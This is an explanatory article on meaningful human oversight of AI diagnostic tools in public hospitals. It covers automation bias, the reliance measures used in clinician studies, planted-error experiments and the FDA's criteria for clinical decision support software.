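# Human oversight of AI-assisted medical diagnosis in public hospitals: what meaningful oversight requires

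## How AI enters a diagnosis and what the human check is for

Human oversight of AI-assisted diagnosis is the practice of having a clinician review what software has found in a patient's scan, slide or record before anyone acts on it. Hospitals rely on this review because the software makes mistakes. Most of the tools are in radiology, which accounted for nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by April 2026, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes how a large teaching hospital in Leeds, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), chooses and tests its AI. Other departments use AI too, often with less regulation. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026)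 gives the examples of risk scores in emergency departments, which hospitals often build themselves, and general-purpose text generators in primary care.

### One scan, from request to signed report

When a patient arrives short of breath, for example, a radiographer might take a chest X-ray. The image goes into the hospital's digital archive and joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be interpreted. A clinician known as the reader, usually a radiologist, interprets the image and writes and signs a report, which the treating doctor acts on. Software can help before the image is taken, by vetting the request, but its influence on the diagnosis begins at the worklist.

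Triage software analyses each new image and sends an alert if it detects a likely emergency, such as a collapsed lung. Under the US rule on these tools, as reproduced by FindLaw, the software may notify clinicians but may not mark a spot on the image or remove a case from the queue. The clinician reading the scans sees an alert or a reordered list and decides whether to open the flagged scan now. If the software misses an emergency, a clinician still reads that scan in its usual turn, though false alarms on other patients' scans can delay it.

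Once the image is open, detection software can outline or highlight suspicious areas. An FDA order in the Federal Register (2020) covers such tools for breast, lung and dental images and describes them as directing the clinician's attention. They are not meant to replace the radiologist's review, prioritize cases or recommend a diagnosis. The reader has to decide whether each mark shows a real abnormality and, harder still, whether the software missed anything. The FDA puts software that calculates a risk of disease in a separate class, computer-aided diagnosis. With these tools, the reader weighs a score against their own impression of the lesion.

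AI can also act as a second reader. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied an NHS programme in which staff were to make their own assessment before looking at the AI's output. The reader then decides whether to change that assessment. In breast screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram, software can replace one of them. If the two readings disagree, a further human decision, known as arbitration, settles whether to call the woman back.

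The newest tools, large language models (LLMs), produce text and can draft a report or suggest a list of diagnoses. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, human oversight in deployment usually means that a radiologist reviews and edits the draft before it enters the patient's record. This differs from judging a mark on an image, because a draft may contain one error among many correct sentences, and a plausible diagnosis makes a clinician less likely to think of a rarer one. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "final filter".

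In all these cases, a person decides what to do with the output before it affects care. Engineers call this a human in the loop. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* contrasts this with a human *on* the loop, where the software acts first and staff check afterwards.

### What the accuracy figures mean for the person checking

The difficulty of the check depends on how often the tool misses a disease and how often it flags people who don't have it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, reports a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% for a triage tool for collapsed lungs, tested on 619 chest X-rays. Suppose a tool with that accuracy screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

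| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 911 | 1,005 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 8,989 | 8,995 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 1,005 flagged people are ill. That share, about 9%, is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the tool's own test set, 139 of the 619 patients had a collapsed lung, so roughly three flags in four were correct. In the screening example, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity would look far less reliable. A reader would be right to overrule nine flags in ten but would have to avoid dismissing the tenth. Among unflagged scans, one in every 1,500 is a missed case, so a reader could work for weeks without seeing one.

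A single figure for overall accuracy does not show this. The tool in the table is correct for 90.8% of people, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes the same point about bone marrow samples, where the plasma cells on which a myeloma diagnosis depends may be as few as 1% of the cells on the slide.

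### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied people in this position, beginning with pilots, long before radiologists had such tools. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights, and their paper *Automation bias* describes it as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. The bias produces two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, defines an error of omission as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. An error of commission is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. In a hospital, a reader who signs off a chest X-ray as normal because the software left a tumour unmarked makes an error of omission.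 Ordering a biopsy of a harmless cyst because the software flagged it is an error of commission.

One of Skitka's experiments shows why the problem is hard to fix. Eighty students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. When the aid failed to flag six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. When it gave six wrong instructions, they followed 3.92 of them on average. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, against about 84 for those without it. They also thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so general distrust of it did not protect them.

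Skitka raised two possible explanations for errors of commission. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look and give it too little weight. A hospital layout that puts the original image in front of the reader helps when people would otherwise not look, but it may do nothing for those who look and give the image too little weight.

Complacency is a related tendency to monitor an automated system poorly when it is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that users are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks at once and nearing the end of a shift, and that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. Those cases are in the "Not flagged" row of the table, where errors are rarest and nothing on the screen draws attention to them.

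In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their airspeed without realising they had set it up wrongly, and the plane slowed until it could no longer fly. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of clinicians and airline safety staff, use the crash to argue that automation changes human responsibility without removing it. They caution that patients vary more than aircraft do and that aviation has stronger central governance. Automatic landing systems also have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them, and Ong and colleagues regard it as an open question whether LLMs can work within such clear limits.

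### What is different about a public hospital

Public hospitals tend to buy AI because they are short of staff. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports that demand for scans in the UK has been growing faster than the supply of radiologists. This makes oversight difficult from the start, because the hospital buys the software to save staff time and then needs some of that time to check the software.

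Public hospitals also buy AI tools by tender, so many of the people who must check a tool don't choose it. In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put AI for chest scans into 66 hospital trusts, grouped in 12 regional networks. Ramsay and colleagues followed ten of the networks. Each received between four and nine bids, and only two of the sixteen competing suppliers won contracts. Some panel members doubted their knowledge of AI and their ability to tell the bids apart, and several complained of more technical paperwork than they could use. Every trust had to take the tool its network selected, even where local clinicians preferred a supplier they already knew.

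The panels also could not rely entirely on certification. Cairns and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial AI tools with the European safety mark, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence to support them.

Public hospitals are also subject to public audit because they spend public money. An auditor can ask what a hospital bought and whether it made patients safer. If the hospital answers that a doctor checks every result, nobody can verify that without records.

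Patients often cannot go to another hospital. Someone who arrives by ambulance does not choose the hospital, and a patient who goes to another trust in the same NHS network may encounter the same software. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) supports a right to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment, but only "where feasible", and it says refusal may be impossible once AI is built into the system. For patients who can neither go elsewhere nor refuse AI, the clinician's review may be the only protection left.

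### The dispute over the clinician's final say

It is disputed whether that review protects anyone. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that it is mostly symbolic because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. They also argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no individual doctor could, and that oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses harm to people who are disadvantaged in more than one way. Someone reviewing one scan at a time would struggle to notice, for instance, that a tool fails more often on older women from one ethnic minority. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

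The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II shares much of the criticism but proposes a different remedy. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts Price's argument that regulators and hospitals both leave some errors for clinicians to catch, and that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to do so. In one of Price's examples, an algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the building's equipment and surroundings instead of signs of disease. No one could detect that problem from a single result. For now, Price would give clinicians narrower, clearly defined roles. In the long run, Price would have regulators test tools for use with minimal supervision and have experts audit random samples.

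Incentives make this worse by encouraging doctors to agree with the AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule, judges it a benign cyst, and then sees an AI tool flag it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. A sensible doctor could accept the flag mainly to avoid that extra work and legal risk.

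The World Medical Association's statement, by contrast, requires a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects care and to keep final authority over it. The argument for this is that someone has to judge what a result means for a particular patient and be accountable for the decision. The association also calls for shared liability and for regular practice so that doctors keep the skills to work without AI.

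A third camp doubts that the human improves the result. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but grants that such tests do not capture the breadth of clinical practice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that a reviewer can add noise, and says that doctors frequently reject correct suggestions in favour of their own first impression. However, *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* cites studies in which radiologists working with AI classified images more accurately than either radiologists or AI alone. Reasoning through a written case and reading an image are different tasks, so neither result settles the question for the other task.

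The World Medical Association and Abulibdeh and colleagues only partly disagree, because the Association is concerned with who should answer for a diagnosis, and Abulibdeh and colleagues with what happens when a hurried clinician looks at the screen. Both could be right, since a hospital physician can be fully accountable for a diagnosis and still catch no errors.

### A working definition and five conditions

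A useful definition of meaningful oversight therefore has to be based on results. Oversight is meaningful when human review corrects the AI's errors, keeps its correct findings, and can be shown to do both. Keeping correct findings matters because a reviewer who overruled everything would catch every error but lose the benefit of the tool.

In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that human judgment needs knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene before it can protect patients. The five conditions below are similar, but they divide knowledge into two and add the need for a record. Each is a claim that evidence could overturn.

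1. Information. The reviewer can see the original image or data, and knows what the tool looks for and where it tends to fail. If reviewers with this information catch no more errors than reviewers without it, the condition is doing no work.
2. Skill. The reviewer could have reached the diagnosis unaided. This can wear away: deskilling is a fall in clinicians' unaided performance after a period of working with AI.
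3. Time. There are enough minutes per case to look again, at the volume the tool generates. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* counts an excess of automated recommendations among the reasons a nominal human in the loop is insufficient.
4. Authority. The reviewer can reject the output without paying the price that the thyroid specialist faces, and someone in the hospital can switch the tool off, a power that *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, lists among the legal requirements.
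5. A record. The hospital keeps the AI's output, the clinician's decision and, where it can get it, the eventual truth from a biopsy or follow-up. Agreement rates alone will not do. In the screening example, a reader who accepted every result without looking would agree with the tool 100% of the time, and so would miss all six of the people it failed to flag.

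## Measuring whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

A hospital that keeps such a record can work out how often its clinicians catch the AI's errors. Most studies instead report accuracy, the share of cases that clinicians get right with and without the AI. Accuracy can rise even when clinicians catch few of the AI's mistakes. If a tool is usually right, it will correct more errors than it introduces, and average accuracy will improve almost regardless of how clinicians handle its wrong outputs.

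An experiment from August 2026 shows both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who treat skin disease 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM tool that searches guidelines and textbooks and lists the passages behind its answer. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

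That average includes 110 wrong answers that physicians corrected after seeing CORA's and 23 right ones that they abandoned. The paper's counts are detailed enough to sort every decision by who was right at the start.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 (6 changed to a wrong answer) | 48 (17 changed to a wrong answer) | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 (110 changed to the right answer) | 44 (none changed to the right answer) | 215 |
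| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was right 644 times, or 87.5% of the time. A physician who copied all of its answers without reading the questions would have scored about five points higher than the physicians did with CORA's help, but would have caught none of its 92 errors. Judging reviewers by accuracy alone would therefore favor the physician who copied, yet researchers usually measure accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

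### Two measures of reliance

When a clinician and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the clinician checked the output or just accepted it. The informative cases are those in which they disagree and one is right. Chanda and colleagues use two measures based on these cases, taken from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of them in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer. In the CORA experiment this was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
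- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of them in which the clinician kept the right answer. This was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance should both be close to 100%. The first measures whether the AI's errors get past the reviewer, and the second measures whether the reviewer keeps the AI's correct findings. They match the two halves of the working definition of meaningful oversight. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, but only 17 of these count against self-reliance. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician, so its advice cannot explain the change.

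AI reliance and self-reliance have to be read together. A physician who always copied CORA's answer would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. One who followed its advice in 60% of disagreements, regardless of quality, would score 60% and 40%. The two scores add up to 100% for anyone who follows advice indiscriminately, however often they follow it. In the CORA experiment they add up to about 129%, so the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They still gave up a right answer in about one in three cases where CORA contradicted it. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 48 such cases, and the 95% confidence interval for self-reliance runs from 51% to 78%.

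Simpler measures do not separate helpful reliance from harmful reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which gives formulas for both reliance measures, also defines two simpler ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. Physicians in the CORA experiment changed their minds in 127 (58%) of the 219 cases where exactly one side was right. That percentage combines 110 corrections with 17 mistakes, so a manager could read it as healthy openness or as excessive deference.

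According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers add the two measures, some take their ratio and some keep them separate. A review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), identifies three competing views of what reliance is and gaps in how researchers measure it. Hospitals have good reason to keep the two measures separate, because dismissing a correct cancer warning and accepting a false one do different kinds of damage, and a combined score does not show which error clinicians are making.

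### How citations weakened resistance

The passages CORA displayed helped indicate whether its answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when most of the raters found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8% when they did not. It was therefore sensible to trust a supported answer, and doing so helped physicians correct their mistakes. When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) after seeing a supporting passage, and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) after seeing none.

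When CORA was wrong, passages that seemed to support its answer often misled physicians. They kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when they found such a passage, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they found none.

Physicians who saw apparent support switched in 77% of the cases where they should have and 65% of the cases where they should not have. Without apparent support, the figures were 34% and 8%. Physicians who saw apparent support were therefore more willing to switch but less able to tell when they should. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

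This result is tentative, partly because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded may have rated them generously. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the citations or include a group that saw answers without them, and the striking percentages rest on 23 and 25 decisions. Still, the overall self-reliance of 64.6% averages two very different situations. A hospital that tests its reviewers only on implausible errors would get a figure near the 92% and be wrongly reassured.

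### Experiments with planted errors

Real tools may be wrong too seldom to study conveniently, so researchers often plant errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists this way in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

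| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced readers are susceptible to bad advice. They don't prove that radiologists follow AI blindly, although people often cite them as proof. The size of the drop is a poor guide to practice because the study used no real AI, no patient depended on the answer, and the planted error rate of 30% was, as Sánchez points out, far above that of tools in clinical use. The study also compared good advice with bad advice, so part of the inexperienced readers' drop from 79.7% to 19.8% came from losing helpful advice and the rest from being misled.

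A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided reading. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

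Both experiments concern errors of commission. Errors of omission receive less attention, but Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This comparison does show harm relative to working alone, although the sample of readers was small and the researchers had deliberately loaded the test set with AI errors.

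*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

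Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Because three of the six cases contained no planted error, these averages probably understate the effect on the other three. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, which further reduces the measured difference.

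Even after 20 hours of training, these physicians did worse with bad AI advice than with good advice. The training may still have helped them, but the trial cannot show whether it did because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. A physician who sensibly ignored every flawed recommendation could still have scored below a colleague who received good advice on the same case. Nor can the two reliance measures be calculated from the result, because they require each physician's own answer before the advice. A related trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues on 72 physicians.

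### Why the harm can look tiny

A trial in lung pathology looks very reassuring compared with these results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. Across the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. A pathologist who was right without the AI adopted its wrong diagnosis in only 12 pairs, or 0.2% of the total.

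However, the pathologists were not noticeably better at resisting wrong advice. In 34 pairs, the pathologist was right when working alone and the AI was wrong, and the pathologist stayed right in 22 of them. Relative self-reliance was therefore 64.7%, almost the same as for CORA. Relative AI reliance was 59.3% (473 of 797), slightly lower than for CORA.

The harm rate is the share of all decisions in which AI advice leads a clinician to abandon a correct judgment. It is tiny because it is the product of three rates: how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right in those cases, and how often the clinician then gives up the right answer.

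| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 12.5% (92 of 736) | 2.3% (120 of 5,264) |
| Clinician right without the AI in those cases | 52.2% (48 of 92) | 28.3% (34 of 120) |
| Clinician then gave up the right answer | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 35.3% (12 of 34) |
| Share of all decisions | 2.3% (17 of 736) | 0.2% (12 of 5,264) |

The harm differs tenfold between the studies, entirely because of the top two rows. Only the third row describes the human check, and its values are nearly identical across the studies. Such a close match is partly luck. With 34 cases, the true self-reliance in the pathology trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 79%, and some changes of diagnosis may be ordinary inconsistency over the four-week gap. But there is no sign that the lower harm came from clinicians being more vigilant.

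A tool's error rate can change after installation, for example when a laboratory buys a new slide scanner. If the lung tool were wrong as often as CORA and the pathologists behaved as before, harmful adoptions would rise from about one case in 440 to one in 80. A hospital that had recorded only the 0.2% rate of harmful adoptions would have no warning of this rise.

The same trial also gives a reason for caution about teaching clinicians to be more suspicious of AI. In 324 pairs, 27 times the number of harmful adoptions, the AI was right but the pathologist was wrong both without it and with it. With a tool this accurate, pathologists miss far more correct diagnoses by failing to use good advice than by accepting bad advice, and training that made them doubt everything would probably make patients worse off.

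Another study of pathologists has a low headline figure for a different reason. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that line. In 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), someone who had been right alone moved to the wrong side in agreement with the AI.

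Only 29 estimates moved the other way, from wrong to right. By this test, which concerns the decision that affects the patient's treatment, more experts followed the AI into an error than out of one. Yet when there was no time limit, the average distance between the estimates and the true percentages shrank with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

Small shifts in judgment can produce such reversals. Psychologists measure these shifts with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI's figure is 36%, and the pathologist settles on 28%. The weight of advice is 8 divided by 16, or 0.5, and this reasonable-looking compromise moves the sample over the 25% line. In the experiment, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in the final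 estimates, and the expert's own figure had a weight of 0.55.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and no harmful switch was possible. It is not comparable to the 35% from the CORA and lung studies, which counts only cases where the clinician's initial answer was right. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%, but such rates depend as much on the accuracy of the tool and the clinician as on the clinician's willingness to resist the tool's advice.

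### Separating deference from shared difficulty

Doctors and software often find the same cases hard, so a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have made the mistake independently. In the lung trial, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of 120 cases (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as adoption of the erroneous label, but in 81 of those 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong when reading without the AI.

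A simulation in primary care shows how to separate the two. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family physicians in Madrid to hold 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the physician saw diagnoses suggested by an AI that followed the conversation. In the other 120, the AI also suggested diagnoses, but the physician never saw them. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the tool.

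The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (56.9%). These matches don't all show deference to the AI, because when the wrong suggestion was hidden, the physician's diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). At that background rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, which leaves roughly eight that seeing the suggestion might explain.

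Even those eight are uncertain. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 points in the opposite direction to 37 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no deference to a great deal. Physicians who saw the suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who did not. Their consultations took about 11% longer.

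A study can create a comparison by hiding the AI's advice, or by recording each clinician's own answer before showing it, as Chanda and colleagues did. Hiding the advice only allows comparison between groups, so it cannot identify which individual decisions the AI changed. Asking for an answer first may alter how clinicians use the advice. Without either kind of comparison, a figure for agreement with wrong outputs is almost impossible to interpret.

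### Why the results vary so much

The studies differ most obviously in their share of wrong outputs, which was half of the cases for the misled group in the Pakistani trial, 30% in the mammography experiment and 2.3% in the lung trial. More wrong outputs give clinicians more chances to make mistakes, so studies with planted errors exaggerate how often harm would occur with an accurate tool.

They may also underestimate how readily clinicians would accept each error. A clinician who sees a wrong output every few minutes has reason to become wary, while one who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may stop checking, as research on complacency would predict. Self-reliance was similar in the CORA and lung studies despite their very different error rates. This supports neither idea, but the tasks differ too much for it to be strong evidence against them.

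How hard an output is to check depends partly on the task. Sánchez proposes that clinicians gain more from AI in detection tasks because they can verify a mark by looking at the spot, while checking a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This would fit a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to take up much good advice, but the trial did not measure why, and Sánchez presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The mammography experiment also suggests that the explanation does not hold for all image tasks, because many radiologists followed wrong suggestions while looking at the image. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image, so the form of the output may matter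 more than whether the clinician is looking at an image or text.

Case difficulty also appears to matter. In the Madrid simulation, the AI raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest, where physicians were usually right without it. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how often unaided physicians got a case wrong. If those physicians did badly on a case by chance, it counted as hard and the AI then seemed to help more.

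Experience offers some protection against wrong outputs, as it did for radiologists in the mammogram and brain-scan studies. The more experienced participants in the tumour-cell study also moved less towards the AI's figure. In the lung trial, the AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. Junior staff therefore have the most to gain from a good tool, but the image-reading experiments suggest that they are also the most exposed to its mistakes. If trainees cover the night shift, a hospital that measures only its consultants' reliance on the AI will learn little about reliance at night.

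Confidence is a less dependable guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. High confidence after seeing the output may therefore only reflect agreement with it. Time pressure from a ten-second countdown did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 of 280 with or without it, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without.

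Finally, the studies differ in whether clinicians recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. Chanda's physicians did so moments before, and they kept about two-thirds of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggested rating as they read each mammogram, and between 20% and 46% of their ratings were right when the suggestion was wrong. These results cannot show whether answering first helped, because none of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to judge before or after seeing the output. The tasks, specialties and error rates also differed, and Dratsch's figure includes mammograms that the radiologists would have misjudged without the AI.

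Clinicians also defer to bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Persuading clinicians to trust software less than people would therefore not eliminate the problem.

### What written cases cannot show about a ward

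Most of this evidence comes from written cases, simulated patients or image sets with a known answer. The physicians in Chanda's study spent 20 to 30 minutes on their questions and were not allowed to consult colleagues or textbooks. A hospital doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these may expose a wrong output before it does harm. In that respect, the experiments could make oversight look weaker than it is.

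Other features of hospital work could make clinicians less likely to catch wrong outputs than these studies suggest. Volunteers in a study know that someone is assessing them and have only one task, while a clinician on a ward may be answering a pager and may have used the tool thousands of times. Pressure on a real pathologist comes from a pile of unread slides, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a ten-second timer imitates it only crudely. The volunteers also faced none of the consequences for disagreeing with the tool that the thyroid specialist faced in the earlier example. These studies don't show which set of influences is stronger, so a hospital should not assume that its own clinicians will resist two wrong outputs in three.

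A hospital cannot easily measure how often its own clinicians catch wrong outputs. Written test cases come with correct answers, but a hospital may not learn the correct diagnosis for a real patient until a biopsy months later, or may never learn it if the patient was cleared and went elsewhere. Override rates in routine use are easier to collect, but they do not show whether the clinician or the AI was right.

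The other obstacle is that the relevant cases are rare. Relative self-reliance depends on cases where the clinician would have been right and the AI is wrong, and the lung trial produced 34 of these in 5,264 pairs of readings, about one in 155. At that rate, a hospital would need about 15,500 pairs, each with an aided and an unaided diagnosis, to collect 100. Collecting them would take even longer with a more accurate tool. The practical alternative is a test set with extra cases that the AI is known to get wrong, mixed with enough correct outputs that reviewers do not start to expect mistakes.

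## Deciding which tools need which safeguards

Training, monitoring, record-keeping and testing reviewers on known errors all take staff time. A hospital cannot do all of this for every tool it uses, so it has to work out which ones could seriously harm a patient and concentrate on those.

The safeguards a tool with one job needs usually depend on which decision its output informs, what happens to the patient if an error goes unnoticed, and whether anyone will look at the original scan or record afterwards. A false alert on the radiology worklist delays other patients, but a reader still opens every scan. Software that replaces one of the two readers of a mammogram needs stricter safeguards because it removes a person who might have seen the cancer. A summary of a patient's history can be riskier than it looks, because the next doctor may read it instead of the full history.

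General-purpose software is harder to classify because the same chat tool can draft a parking notice and summarise a cancer patient's record. A hospital can classify it by the maker's stated purpose or by how staff use it. The stated purpose is written down, available before purchase and specific enough to test against, but it does not cover uses the maker didn't anticipate. Classifying by use covers those only if the hospital keeps track of what staff are doing, since they can put the tool to a new use by typing a different request.

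### Device rules and the maker's purpose

Medical device law mostly takes the first approach. In the US, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA reissued its guidance on that exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To escape regulation as a device, software must pass all four of these tests:

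1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

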